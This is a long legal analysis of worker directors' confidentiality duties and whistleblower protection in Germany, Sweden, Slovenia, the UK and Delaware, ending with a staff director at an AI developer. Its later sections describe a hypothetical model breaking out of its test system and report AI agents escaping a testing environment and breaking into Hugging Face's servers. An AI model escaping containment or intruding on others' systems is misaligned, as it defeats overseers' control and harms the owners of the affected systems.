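Whistleblower protection depends on whether a director is a "worker", which normally means someone with a contract to do work personally for somebody who is not their client or customer. A director who also has an ordinary job at the company qualifies through that job. A non-executive director from outside has a weaker claim. If she is paid and her appointment letter requires her to do the work herself, she can reasonably argue that the letter is such a contract, but if she merely holds an office under the company's articles, she may have no such contract.

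In 2019 the UK Supreme Court extended whistleblower protection to a judge who had no contract, because excluding judges violated their human rights. An outside director might try a similar argument, but she could not be sure of winning because Parliament has not put directors on the list of protected people.

British law is in some ways more generous than German law to the people it covers. A worker can make a protected disclosure to their own employer, so a technician who told the board about the readings would probably be protected from that moment. In Germany, speaking up at a board meeting does not count as a report. British law also covers dangers to health and safety and environmental damage, even where nobody has broken the law. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest.

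According to Parker, tribunals can award unlimited compensation and can order the employer to keep paying a dismissed employee while the case continues. But the board seat is much less secure than in Germany, because shareholders can remove a director by a simple majority without giving a reason.

### Which rules leave more room to speak

For the technician, the most useful foreign rules would be the Swedish ones that let her consult her union before she reports, while the facts are still uncertain, and that stop the company from dismissing her for a breach of confidentiality. Swedish and French whistleblower law would also help her with conduct that is dangerous but legal, which German law mostly does not cover.

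Rules would restrict a worker director most when they let the people she suspects decide what is secret. For example, a French chair can declare information confidential, and a Swedish board majority can tighten secrecy. Bans on holding other offices remove conflicts of loyalty, but they also cut a director off from people who could tell her whether a suspicion is plausible.

Copying only the attractive rules from other countries could go wrong. Munkholm cites the labour lawyer Otto Kahn-Freund's warning that rules closely tied to a country's power structures are hard to transplant. Sweden's custom of informing the union's board depends on an established union with a collective agreement and officials who can keep a secret. In a company without such a union, a director with the same permission might have nobody suitable to tell.

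## What worker directors do with confidential information in practice

Few breaches of secrecy reach a court, so judgments are weak evidence of how worker directors usually behave. Interviews and surveys suggest that some share more than the rules allow, mostly with works councils and sometimes with management's quiet approval. Researchers have much less evidence about what worker directors do when they suspect misconduct by company leaders.

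### Labels and leaks in Slovenia

Franca and Doherty (2020) look most closely at what worker directors do with confidential information in *Careless whispers*. They held 36 interviews at 12 large Slovenian companies in October and November 2017. At each company they spoke to a worker director, a works councillor without a board seat, and either the chief executive or a shareholder-side board member, so they could compare three accounts of the same boardroom.

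Senior managers labelled all board papers confidential in eight companies, most in three, and only some in one. Four company leaders said it was safer to label everything. Five worker directors thought the people who wrote the papers were protecting themselves, and a third of the works councillors blamed mistrust of workers. People in all three groups thought managers sometimes abused the label, and one leader called it "hollow".

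Half of the Slovenian leaders recalled past leaks to the media, but they generally traced these to shareholder representatives. The leaders had no obvious reason to excuse the worker side, so their claim is more credible than the same claim from a worker director would be. Franca and Doherty also cite a 2016 book by Jeremy Waddington and Aline Conchon, who found that companies in several European countries label almost everything the board discusses as confidential. Managers there feared leaks by worker directors more than leaks by shareholder representatives. If the Slovenian leaders remember correctly, blanket labels mainly restrict worker directors, who caused few of the leaks.

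Still, half of the leaders is about six people, and nobody counted the leaks. All but one of the companies were partly state-owned, and state nominees may have political reasons to talk to journalists that private investors' nominees don't have. The Slovenian Directors' Association also helped arrange the interviews, which may have made some worker directors more guarded.

British companies also worried that worker directors could not handle confidential information, according to research reported by Personnel Today, a trade magazine. The researchers found that companies with worker directors had managed this well, but there were hardly any such companies to study. According to Board Agenda, only one company chose to appoint worker directors after the 2018 corporate governance code, joining four that already had them.

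### What directors tell the works council

Almost half of the Slovenian worker directors never consulted the works council before a board meeting. The others decided whether to consult it depending on the subject. Half of the leaders thought such consultation was acceptable if the board was going to discuss the position of the workers, and the other half thought it was never acceptable.

Over half of the works councillors believed that worker directors must report to them after board meetings, and only three mentioned that a duty of confidentiality might prevent this. Slovenian works councils nominate worker directors and can recall them, so a director who says nothing may lose their seat.

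Some companies dealt with this conflict through what Franca and Doherty call "under-the-table" understandings. Leaders let worker directors pass particular information to the works council, although nobody formally lifted the duty of secrecy. They said they would withdraw this permission if a director abused it. Other worker directors shared information on their own initiative or under pressure from councillors. One said that if management labelled everything affecting workers confidential, worker directors "will find a way to submit the information to the works council".

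Support for such disclosure was weaker when the researchers asked about it as a general rule. Only about a fifth of the leaders and worker directors favoured giving the council confidential board information. Even among the works councillors, half doubted that their colleagues could handle it properly. One leader had seen a worker director send text messages about a board discussion while it was still going on, and asked how 15 works councillors would behave. Yet most leaders did not clearly condemn improper disclosure to the council. They pointed out that the council had its own rights to information, which made the limits on disclosure harder to define.

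If managers in Germany have let a worker director brief her works council on investment plans for years, she could reasonably argue that they have waived secrecy on that subject, though not on an inquiry into the chief executive.

An unwritten arrangement could even make her position worse. If she had also passed on a few matters the waiver did not cover, the chief executive could ignore those disclosures until she mentioned the fume readings, then cite them all as a pattern of disloyalty. She could reply that he had tolerated the earlier ones, but she would have to prove an unwritten understanding.

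None of the worker directors or works councillors mentioned disclosing information to a union. Franca and Doherty suggest this may be because many of them were already union representatives. Seven of the 12 worker directors were, and three chaired both the works council and the local union. In such companies, the local union's leader may know what the board discussed without anyone having told the union.

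The leaders unanimously wanted zero tolerance for disclosures to outsiders. Worker directors and works councillors also saw the need for secrecy, but they were more willing to consider going to the media, especially if the management board might be acting unlawfully. This is the study's only finding that bears directly on misconduct, and it concerns what people said they would consider, which they could say without having to weigh evidence or risk their jobs. A German director who went to the media without first reporting to an authority would usually lose whistleblower protection.

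### Why directors keep quiet

A worker director may say nothing because the law forbids disclosure, because harmless information has been labelled confidential and so looks secret, or because they would lose management's goodwill by speaking. These causes often occur together, but they need different remedies.

If the legal duty were the main reason for directors' silence, they would stay silent about, say, a planned takeover but talk freely about an investment that the company had already announced. Some evidence fits this. For *Taken on board*, Gold (2011) interviewed 20 unionised worker directors in 13 European countries. According to Franca and Doherty, he found that confidentiality was the most serious problem they faced, particularly how to handle sensitive information about strategy and operations. Gold nevertheless concluded that worker directors influence strategy by making sure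 that boards consider organised labour's views at an early stage, which suggests that directors who say little outside the boardroom may still speak up in board meetings.

Directors also keep quiet about routine papers, which the legal duty does not explain. A plausible reason is that these papers are routinely labelled confidential. More than half of the Slovenian worker directors said that this labelling strongly affected their relationship with the works council. Those who felt free to do their work despite the labels also sat on the council, where they could ask their own questions about subjects from the board's agenda. Franca and Doherty are uneasy about this because a system that works only for people with several offices leaves worker representation to very few people.

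The best evidence on whether it helps to challenge confidentiality labels comes from European works councils, which represent a multinational company's employees across several countries and have no seat on its board. *What is said in European Works Councils stays there* (2019), a set of case studies, found that councils that actively challenged management could reduce the amount of information labelled confidential and speak more freely to the workforce. But in the cases described in *EWC Confidential* (2020), representatives facing strict secrecy rules did not get earlier or more sensitive information, whether they challenged management or compromised with it. Managers who have to remove a confidentiality label can respond by sharing less information.

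A worker director is better placed to object than a member of a European works council, because managers must report to the board in any case. German law also treats a confidentiality label only as evidence that information is secret, so the technician could ask the chair what harm disclosure would do. The answer would help her with an ordinary investment paper, but less with the fume readings, which nobody labelled.

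Management's goodwill seems to matter most where worker directors have little power of their own. Most Slovenian worker directors and works councillors said that management shared more information when the company was doing well. The legal duty of secrecy could partly explain this, since a leak does more damage when lenders and customers are already nervous. But the understandings that leaders could withdraw at will are hard to explain by law or labels alone.

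The largest survey of worker directors shows how many of them might need management's goodwill. Between 2009 and 2012, the European Trade Union Institute sent questionnaires to 17,430 worker directors, of whom 4,124 replied. Waddington and Conchon (2014), in *The UK policy challenges implicit in board-level employee representation*, report how they described their part in the board's work:

| What the director does | All | Germany and Austria | Nordic countries | France and Luxembourg |
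|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps to manage the company by taking part in decisions | 12.6% | 11.5% | 14.6% | 0.7% |
| Discusses matters until the board reaches a shared position | 20.4% | 15.8% | 23.5% | 7.5% |
| Controls management through supervision | 21.7% | 31.5% | 11.0% | 10.9% |
| Gives a view, but others decide | 29.2% | 28.9% | 30.2% | 60.5% |
| Receives information, with little chance to discuss it | 16.0% | 12.2% | 20.7% | 20.4% |

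Altogether, 45% said they were only consulted or informed. Among directors whose companies had restructured in the previous two years, 32% thought they had been influential or very influential in the process, and 41% thought they had little or no influence. In Germany and Austria the two groups were almost equal, at 33% and 35%.

Worker directors who cannot win a vote have to rely on persuasion, which is easier if the chief executive takes their calls and tells them about plans early. Openly accusing the chief executive would end that access. This is an inference from the figures on influence, because the briefing has no figures on confidentiality or on how often directors report back to employees. About a quarter of the people who received the questionnaire returned it, and their replies record how influential directors felt, which may differ from how influential they were.

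The remedy for a worker director's silence about misconduct depends on its cause. Whistleblower law can help a director who keeps quiet only because of the legal duty of secrecy, and training can help one who too readily assumes that anything marked confidential must stay secret. Neither replaces the informal access that a director loses by accusing the chief executive. A director may also stay silent in the boardroom to preserve goodwill, even though she owes the other directors no secrecy there.

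### Whether worker directors improve company reporting

Researchers have not measured whether worker directors reduce bribery or the falsification of safety data. The closest quantitative work is on earnings management, in which managers use accounting choices or unusual transactions to make profits look better or worse. Some earnings management is fraud, but much of it is legal.

Most studies look for manipulation in accruals, the difference between a company's reported profit and the cash from its operations. A company that delivers €10 million of goods in December and receives payment in March legitimately reports the profit in December, before it has the cash. Researchers use a statistical model to predict a company's normal accruals from figures such as its change in revenue and its stock of buildings and machinery, and they treat the remainder as abnormal. Large abnormal accruals may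 indicate manipulation or just an unusual year.

In *The Sheep Watching the Shepherd* (2022), Overland and Samani applied this method to companies listed in Stockholm between 2006 and 2014. In a summary for the European Accounting Association, they report that companies with worker directors had lower abnormal accruals and made fewer excessive cuts to research spending. During the pay negotiations of 2010 and 2011, these companies also had fewer of the abnormal accruals that make profits look smaller. This makes sense because a company that appears poor can resist a pay claim more easily, which gives worker directors good reason to notice such accruals.

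Swedish employees can choose whether to fill their board seats, and in more than half of the study's observations they had not. Overland and Samani think a director's duties and the risk of being sued probably explain part of this. The choice makes the results harder to interpret, because if employees more often take seats in well-run companies, those companies would report more honestly even if worker directors did nothing. Gregoric and colleagues, in *When do employees choose to be represented on the board of directors*, study this choice as a weighing of costs and benefits, so companies with and without worker directors may differ from the start. Overland and Samani adjusted for selection, but such adjustments cannot rule out every difference.

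A Norwegian study, *Corporate Governance and Earnings Management in a Nordic Perspective* (2020), also found less earnings management in companies with worker directors. It used quarterly accounts from 2014 to 2017 for 49 companies listed in Oslo. The researchers started with 168 but excluded the rest, mostly because of missing data. In a sample this small, a few unusual companies could affect the result considerably.

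German law allows a better comparison because it first requires worker directors at 500 domestic employees. Gleason, Kieback and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring or payroll maximization?*, studied listed companies with fewer than 1,000 domestic employees between 2009 and 2015. Their main sample contained 978 annual observations from 214 companies. On average, companies with and without worker directors had similar abnormal accruals.

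Differences appeared only among companies that made their profits look unusually low or unusually high. In both groups, those with worker directors had accruals closer to normal. At the lowest tenth of the distribution, the gap was 0.041, a little over a third of the measure's standard deviation. This gap was statistically significant only at the weakest conventional level, so it could easily be chance.

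Gleason and colleagues then looked at cases where honest reporting and employees' interests conflict. A factory can raise its reported profit by making more goods than it can sell, which spreads fixed costs over more units and gives workers more hours. Worker directors were not associated with less of this overproduction, although they were associated with smaller cuts to administrative spending, which can lead to job losses. The pattern was similar for tax planning, which was generally more moderate in companies with worker directors. But in companies with high foreign sales, where tax planning might move jobs abroad, worker directors were associated only with less aggressive planning, and not with more planning where companies did too little.

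The researchers conclude that worker directors put pay and jobs ahead of monitoring when the two conflict. The production result comes from only 235 annual observations, and not finding less overproduction does not prove that worker directors supported it. A small company's accounts also cannot show what anyone said in the boardroom. Still, the conclusion fits the Swedish finding that worker directors seemed most useful when misleading accounts would have hurt employees in pay talks.

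The same reasoning suggests that the technician's fellow worker directors may disagree about what to do. Those from other plants might prefer to fix the problem quietly rather than have an investigation that could cost jobs there. Gleason and colleagues also cite research linking worker directors to higher executive pay, which they read as a sign of an alliance between managers and workers. Such an alliance would give the chief executive support from worker directors as well as shareholder directors. However, the companies in their study were far smaller than the technician's, and worker directors normally held only a third of the seats.

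### Misconduct that nobody records

Lafuente observes that comparative research on worker directors has concentrated on how boards work and on economic effects such as productivity and innovation, in countries where such directors are well established. The interviews and surveys mostly concern restructuring, jobs and relations with works councils. Management eventually tells employees about these matters, whereas a chief executive who falsified safety readings never intends to tell them. Whether a director would share a closure plan a month early may therefore not predict whether they would report a crime.

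Questionnaires are a poor way to find out what worker directors do when they learn of misconduct. If a director reports no misconduct, the company may have been honest, the leaders may have deceived the board, or the director may have known and kept quiet. A director who is helping to hide an offence is unlikely to admit it in writing. Where the European Trade Union Institute could not obtain a list of worker directors, as for German boards with one-third employee representation, it sent the questionnaire through their companies. It approached 3,898 companies and received 578 replies from worker directors. A director in conflict with management may not have trusted the company to handle the form, or may never have seen it.

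Official records contain only the offences that somebody discovered. Suppose 100 companies with worker directors commit ten frauds and investigators uncover five, while 100 similar companies without them commit twenty and investigators uncover four. Worker directors would have halved fraud and made its discovery more likely, yet the records would show more fraud in their companies.

An anonymous survey could ask worker directors whether they had learned of conduct they believed unlawful, whom they told first, and what happened next. Including former directors would reach people who no longer depend on the company for a job. Comparing the answers with those of shareholder representatives on the same boards would show whether worker directors are quicker to speak up. The survey would miss every case in which the chief executive hid the conduct from the whole board.

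## Which duties would bind a staff director at an AI developer

None of the leading AI developers appears to have a worker director. The duties of a staff director, meaning someone elected to the board by an AI developer's employees, therefore have to be worked out from the law that binds these companies' current directors. For most American developers, this is the law of Delaware, the state where many large US companies register.

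Suppose the staff of a San Francisco company incorporated in Delaware elect one of its safety researchers to the board, and she keeps her research job. At a board meeting, the head of security mentions that the chief executive had a failed test left out of the public safety report on a new model. During the test, the model had broken out of the closed computer system it was supposed to work in. The chair moves on to the next item.

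### Who chooses the directors

| Developer | Legal form | Who chooses its directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group | Delaware public benefit corporation | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit |
| Anthropic | Delaware public benefit corporation | Stockholders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind | Ordinary Delaware corporation | Stockholders |
| Mistral AI | French simplified joint-stock company | Shareholders, under the company's articles |

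A public benefit corporation is a US company form whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects.

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its chair announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit would stay in control, with a stake then worth about $130 billion (Taylor, 2025). The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. It has put two chief executives from finance, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, on both boards. It has also added Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, to its own board. Christiano once worked at OpenAI, but its staff did not elect him and cannot recall him.

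The Long-Term Benefit Trust consists of people with no financial stake in Anthropic. According to Anthropic, the trust's appointees became a majority of the board when the pharmaceutical executive Vas Narasimhan joined. Anthropic also lists Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president, as directors. Both work at the company, but they run it, so a staff director would help to oversee them.

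Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. When thousands of Google employees walked out in November 2018 over the company's handling of sexual harassment, the organisers demanded an employee representative on the board, but Alphabet did not create the seat.

French law requires many companies with at least 1,000 employees in France or 5,000 worldwide to give employees board seats. But the requirement applies to the traditional French stock corporation, and Mistral has used a more flexible form, in which the company's articles largely determine how it is run. Hiring more people would therefore not by itself require Mistral to put an employee on its board.

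German co-determination would not help the staff of the American companies either. The composition of a company's board depends on the law of the place where it is registered, and the German statutes apply only to German legal forms and count only employees in Germany. Suppose a Delaware developer sets up a private limited company in Munich with 300 employees. The subsidiary needs no worker directors because it has fewer than 500 employees. If it grew to 600, its employees could elect a third of a supervisory board. But that board would oversee only the Munich managers, who must follow the American parent's instructions, so a worker director there might never hear about a failed test at the parent.

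The subsidiary might claim the German exemption for companies with scientific aims, but that would be difficult if its research mainly served a commercial product.

### Loyalty to the whole company

Delaware directors, like German ones, owe their company duties of care and loyalty. But in an ordinary Delaware corporation such as Alphabet, they must promote the company's value for the benefit of its stockholders. This is close to the shareholder-centred reading of the company's interest in German law.

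Electing a director does not entitle a group to that director's loyalty. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialised business court, confirmed this in Guilbeau v. Footprint in April 2026. One class of stockholders in Footprint International had the right to elect a director. That director voted for a round of financing that ranked them almost last for repayment. In the company's own illustration, they would get back 4% of their investment if the company reached a value of $1.2 billion.

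These stockholders argued that their director must have had an implied duty to protect them. The court disagreed because such a duty would force him to serve two parties whose interests could easily diverge. It cited a 1994 American Bar Association guide, under which directors should use independent judgement for the whole company even if a union had asked for their election.

The other parties had also amended the governance agreement to abolish the seat, and the court found that nothing in the agreement prevented this. If a staff seat depended on a similar agreement, the staff could lose it just when their director became troublesome.

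Mayer Brown's *The Risks of Designated Directorships* (2026), a law firm briefing, discusses the Footprint case alongside two others from the same spring. In Zync v. Porsche, an investor placed one of its employees on a company's three-member board. The company alleged that he stalled urgent financing because he would not act without the investor's approval, and that he demanded confidential data about the investor's competitors and passed it on. The court has not decided whether the allegations are true, but it ruled that they would amount to disloyalty if proved. It also allowed the company to sue the investor for helping him.

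By the same reasoning, a union that told a staff director to hand over board papers could itself face a claim. A union officer on the board would owe loyalty to two organisations, as the Porsche employee did. The safety researcher's position is simpler because she has only one employer, though she is supposed to oversee that employer's managers.

The third case shows how directors may work with the people who appointed them. The chief executive of the Market Basket grocery chain was in a long fight with his sisters, who had appointed three outside directors to the five-member board. These directors consulted the sisters, hired lawyers and publicity advisers without telling him, and finally voted to remove him. The court found no breach of loyalty, because the directors had tried to work with him first and had acted for the company, not as the sisters' agents.

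ArentFox Schiff's *No Advance Notice Required* concludes from the case that a board may dismiss a chief executive without warning. The independent directors of a Delaware company can therefore prepare an inquiry before the chief executive learns of it, even though the company has a single board and the chief executive usually sits on it. They would need better grounds than personal dislike. A record of trying to resolve the matter would also help them, if they can try without putting the evidence at risk.

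### What she may see and whom she may tell

A Delaware director has stronger rights to information than the technician. Fioravanti (2024) restates the law in *Icahn Partners LP et al. v. Francis deSouza et al*: a director's access to company information is "essentially unfettered" and normally includes the advice of the company's lawyers. The staff director can therefore ask on her own for the test logs, the drafts of the safety report and any legal advice about it, whereas the technician needs a majority to inspect the books. If the company refuses, she can sue, as long as her purpose is reasonably related to her work as a director.

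Fioravanti lists three exceptions to her right to legal advice:

- She may have agreed in advance to see less.
- The board may openly form a special committee with its own lawyers.
- She and the company may have become such clear opponents that she can no longer reasonably expect its lawyers to be advising her too.

The company could use each exception against a staff director. It might make a narrow information agreement a condition of creating the seat, or form a committee without her as soon as she asks about the test. The last exception gives her a reason not to threaten a lawsuit before she has read the file.

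Her access also depends on keeping her seat. Chancery Pulse's *This Period at a Glance* (2026), an unofficial digest of Delaware rulings, describes a former director's suit to inspect the records of Tribal Ready, a public benefit corporation. The court dismissed his claim because stockholders had removed him from the board before he sued.

**Sharing with the people who elected her.** The Court of Chancery made the broadest statement in favour of sharing in Kalisman v. Friedman (2013). It said that when a stockholder has chosen a director and everyone understands that the director represents it, the stockholder is generally entitled to the same information as the director. The case involved a hotel company and one of its directors, who had co-founded a fund that owned 13.9% of the company's shares. But the court did not have to decide whether the fund could see the company's legal advice,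 because the director had promised not to pass it on. CalCorporateLaw's *Must Designated Directors Keep A Secret?* (2013) also describes the statement as hard to reconcile with what another Delaware judge had written twenty years earlier.

The Icahn ruling narrowed the idea. Funds controlled by the investor Carl Icahn owned about 1.4% of Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing equipment, and got one of their three nominees, Andrew Teno, elected to its board. Teno worked for another Icahn company. He gave the funds confidential and legally privileged documents about Illumina's $8 billion purchase of the cancer-test developer Grail, which European regulators had ordered Illumina to undo. The funds used the documents to sue Illumina's directors.

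The court struck the material out of the lawsuit. It found that earlier judges had let a director share secrets with a stockholder in two situations. In one, the stockholder had the right to appoint the director, by contract or through its voting power. In the other, the director also ran the stockholder or owed it a duty like a trustee's. Judges had reasoned that such a person cannot forget the company's secrets when acting for the stockholder. Teno was in neither situation, because the funds had only nominated him and he was an ordinary employee. Delaware's Supreme Court declined to hear an early appeal, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits on Sharing Confidential Information with Activists* (2024).

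A staff director could argue that the first situation covers her. If the company had formally given employees the right to choose her, they would have the kind of contractual right that Icahn lacked. Many employees of AI developers also own shares. But the earlier cases all concerned investors, usually a single fund or company that could keep a secret among a few people. Fioravanti adds that even a stockholder entitled to the information may not spread it further. A workforce of several thousand could hardly meet that condition, though a committee of five elected employees might. No Delaware court seems to have decided such a case.

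The second situation fits a union president better than a safety researcher, because the president would have to run the union while knowing the board's secrets. But it would be odd if the director with the most serious conflict of loyalties also had the most freedom to share those secrets. In the cases, judges accepted the conflict because investors had openly bargained for it.

Teno also lost because he had agreed to Illumina's code of conduct, which banned passing on confidential information except as his duties required. The Bayer judgment established that a German company cannot extend its directors' statutory duty of secrecy in this way. A staff director at a Delaware company should therefore read the code before she accepts the seat. The law firm Torys (2024) advises investors' nominees to seek a written right to share information, and staff directors could negotiate for the same right.

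The exception for her duties should let her take advice. Delaware judges have long accepted that a director may have help in examining company records, though a company may be able to object to a helper whose interests conflict with its own. The company would find it hard to reject an independent engineer who has signed a confidentiality agreement, but easy to reject a friend at a competing AI developer, even one who understood the test well.

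In Shocking Technologies v. Michael (2012), a director who represented some of the stockholders thought the company was badly governed. He told its only likely investor that the company was running out of money and had no other offers, so that the investor could insist on changes to the board. The Court of Chancery held that he had been disloyal, even though he believed his criticisms. It awarded no damages because the investor had invested anyway.

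The court vacated the decision in 2015, after the company had gone bankrupt, so it no longer binds anybody, but its reasoning would still appeal to a judge. A staff director who told a large customer about the failed test, hoping that the customer would press the chief executive to publish the result, would be using the company's weakness against it. She would have a better answer than Michael if the customer was in danger, but would first have to explain why she had not gone to the other directors or to an authority.

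### The duty to respond to warning signs

Delaware directors can also be liable for failing to oversee their company. This duty of oversight is named after Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after an investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. In 1996 the Court of Chancery wrote that directors must make a good-faith attempt to set up a system that brings legal problems to the board's attention. In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors breach their duty of loyalty if they make no such attempt, or if they consciously ignore what their system reveals.

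Such claims rarely succeed, because stockholders must show bad faith and not just carelessness. In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim against Blue Bell's directors survive a motion to dismiss. The company's ice cream had given customers listeria infections, and three people died. Managers had received alarming test results for years, but the board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss the subject. The court let the claim proceed because food safety was essential to a company that made only ice cream.

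A court could well regard the control of dangerous models as equally essential to an AI developer. After the events of 2026, directors would find it harder to call the risk remote. In July, OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opens a lawsuit by four advocacy groups against five developers, alleges that OpenAI did not discover the incident until days later. The plaintiffs are trying to win a case, and a late discovery does not prove that the board had no reporting system. But directors who knew of the Hugging Face incident and then heard about a hidden containment failure would struggle to say they had missed its significance.

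The staff director faces little legal risk from this duty if she acts. She can ask for the logs, put the matter on the agenda, call for an independent review and have her vote recorded. A German board member may have to prove she was careful, but a Delaware director who asked the right questions and lost the vote has not acted in bad faith. The company's charter can protect directors from damages for negligence, though not for disloyalty.

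The Caremark duty mostly concerns compliance with the law. In 2009, the Court of Chancery refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for misjudging a business risk after stockholders accused them of ignoring the danger of risky mortgages. The Caremark cases would therefore help a staff director much less if the chief executive released a model that alarmed the company's safety researchers but broke no law.

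### What public benefit status adds

The directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated public purpose. This duty resembles the pluralist reading in Germany, but it can reach further because it clearly covers people outside the company. If an escaped model could damage a hospital's computers, the directors would have to consider the interests of the hospital's patients.

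In July 2026 the Court of Chancery considered this duty in a case about MPower Financing, which lends to international students. Its board had approved a rescue that raised two lenders' stake from 25% to nearly 85%. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) explains that when an ordinary company sells control, its board must seek the best price reasonably available. The court held that this rule does not apply to public benefit corporations and dismissed the stockholders' claims.

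The ruling lets directors put safety above profit, but it also protects them if they do the opposite. Wachtell Lipton (2026) say the statute treats the duty as satisfied if a director's decision is informed and disinterested, and a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve it. The board could decide that the benefits of an early release outweigh the failed test. According to Reed Smith, the court suggested that closer scrutiny might sometimes apply, but did not say what that would involve.

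Employees and members of the public cannot sue to enforce the balance, but stockholders can if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

Directors of OpenAI Group have an additional obligation to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. OpenAI committed to this rule in October 2025, during reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A staff director at OpenAI Group could therefore object if a colleague argued for hiding the failed test to protect a share sale.

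It is less certain that any of this would let her speak outside the boardroom. She could argue that the company has no legitimate interest in keeping secrets that endanger the people it exists to benefit. The company could reply that the statute governs how the board as a whole runs the business, and does not authorise each director to act on her own view of the right balance. That reply is persuasive against disclosure to the press or the workforce, but weaker against disclosure to a regulator, since few readings of a public benefit would include deceiving a regulator.

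### Which whistleblower laws would cover her

American whistleblower statutes mostly protect employees, so a staff director's job may matter more than her seat:

| Law | Outside director | Employee | Staff director who is also an employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Only if responsible for certain safety risks | Through the job, if it is such a job |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No, but an older labour law applies | Through the older labour law |
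| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US trade-secret immunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | No | Yes, mainly at listed companies | Through the job |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Can report, but has no job to protect | Yes, after a report to the securities regulator | Through the job |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | Not named | Would be covered | Through the job |

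California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It has stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The act forbids covered developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model that evades its developer's control.

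The whistleblower rules protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The safety researcher probably qualifies, but a lawyer or recruiter elected instead probably would not, even if they had heard the same remark.

A covered employee may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague authorized to investigate or correct the problem. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The danger need not involve a breach of the law, so the Act covers some of the dangerous but legal conduct that German law leaves out. The Act does not cover reports to journalists.

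The omitted test could meet either condition. If the safety report described the model as contained and the chief executive knew otherwise, the report may be misleading about a catastrophic risk. But the staff director would have to connect the escape to harm on the scale the Act requires. A model that escaped its test environment to look up an answer would be worrying, but it would not obviously threaten 50 lives.

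The Act sets no condition on how an employee learned of the problem, so the researcher could argue that hearing about it in the boardroom makes no difference. The company might answer that she reported as a director and broke a director's duty. The Act bars developers from using a policy or contract to stop a covered employee from making such reports, which favours her, but it does not mention duties that arise from a board seat. It also forbids retaliation by the developer, but the power to vote her off the board belongs to the stockholders.

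Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company, and must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors at least every quarter. They need not share a report with an officer or director who is accused in it. A staff director would therefore receive reports from colleagues who had never spoken to her.

Colleagues who took a report directly to her might have less protection. The board acts as a body, so a single director has no authority over other employees, and a company could argue that she is not a recipient the Act recognises. Colleagues would do better to use the anonymous channel and let the report reach her that way.

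New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but its sponsors removed the whistleblower rules that were in an early draft. An older New York labour law protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Anyone reporting to a public body must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer first. The law does not protect an outside director who is neither an employee nor a contractor.

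**The European Union.** Since August 2026, the EU Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The Directive covers board members, so a director of Mistral would qualify without also being an employee. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The Act also applies to American companies that offer such models in Europe.

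The San Francisco researcher could therefore send her evidence to the EU's AI Office, which opened a channel for such reports in November 2025. The Directive probably would not protect her afterwards, because it works through the national laws of member states, and a California court would not normally apply French or German employment law to a dismissal in San Francisco. A colleague at the company's Paris office would have a much better claim to protection.

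**Trade secrets.** A 2016 federal law gives immunity to any individual, including a director, who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. This is useful at an AI developer, where test results and model designs are often trade secrets. But the immunity covers only claims under trade-secret law, so the company could still dismiss a staff director or accuse her of breaching her contract or her duty of loyalty. The immunity also does not cover disclosures about conduct she knows to be legal.

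A company that raises money while hiding a serious safety failure may be deceiving investors in breach of securities law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report such fraud to a federal agency, Congress or a superior. It applies to companies with publicly traded securities, such as Alphabet, and to some of their contractors. It does not protect directors in their role as directors.

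The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also applies to unlisted companies, but since a Supreme Court ruling in 2018 it protects only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator. The regulator can pay them 10% to 30% of the penalties if these exceed $1 million. Directors usually cannot claim this reward for misconduct that others reported to them, which is how the staff director learned of the failed test. Exceptions apply, for instance, if 120 days have passed since she told the audit committee.

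A separate rule of the regulator forbids anyone to hinder a person from contacting its staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The rule also protects people who are not employees, so the company could not use its code of conduct to stop a director from contacting the regulator's staff about such a breach.

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect employees, former employees and contractors who report breaches of federal law involving AI, certain security weaknesses, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. This would close much of the gap in protection nationwide for people who report dangerous but legal conduct. The bill does not mention directors and does not appear to have become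 law.

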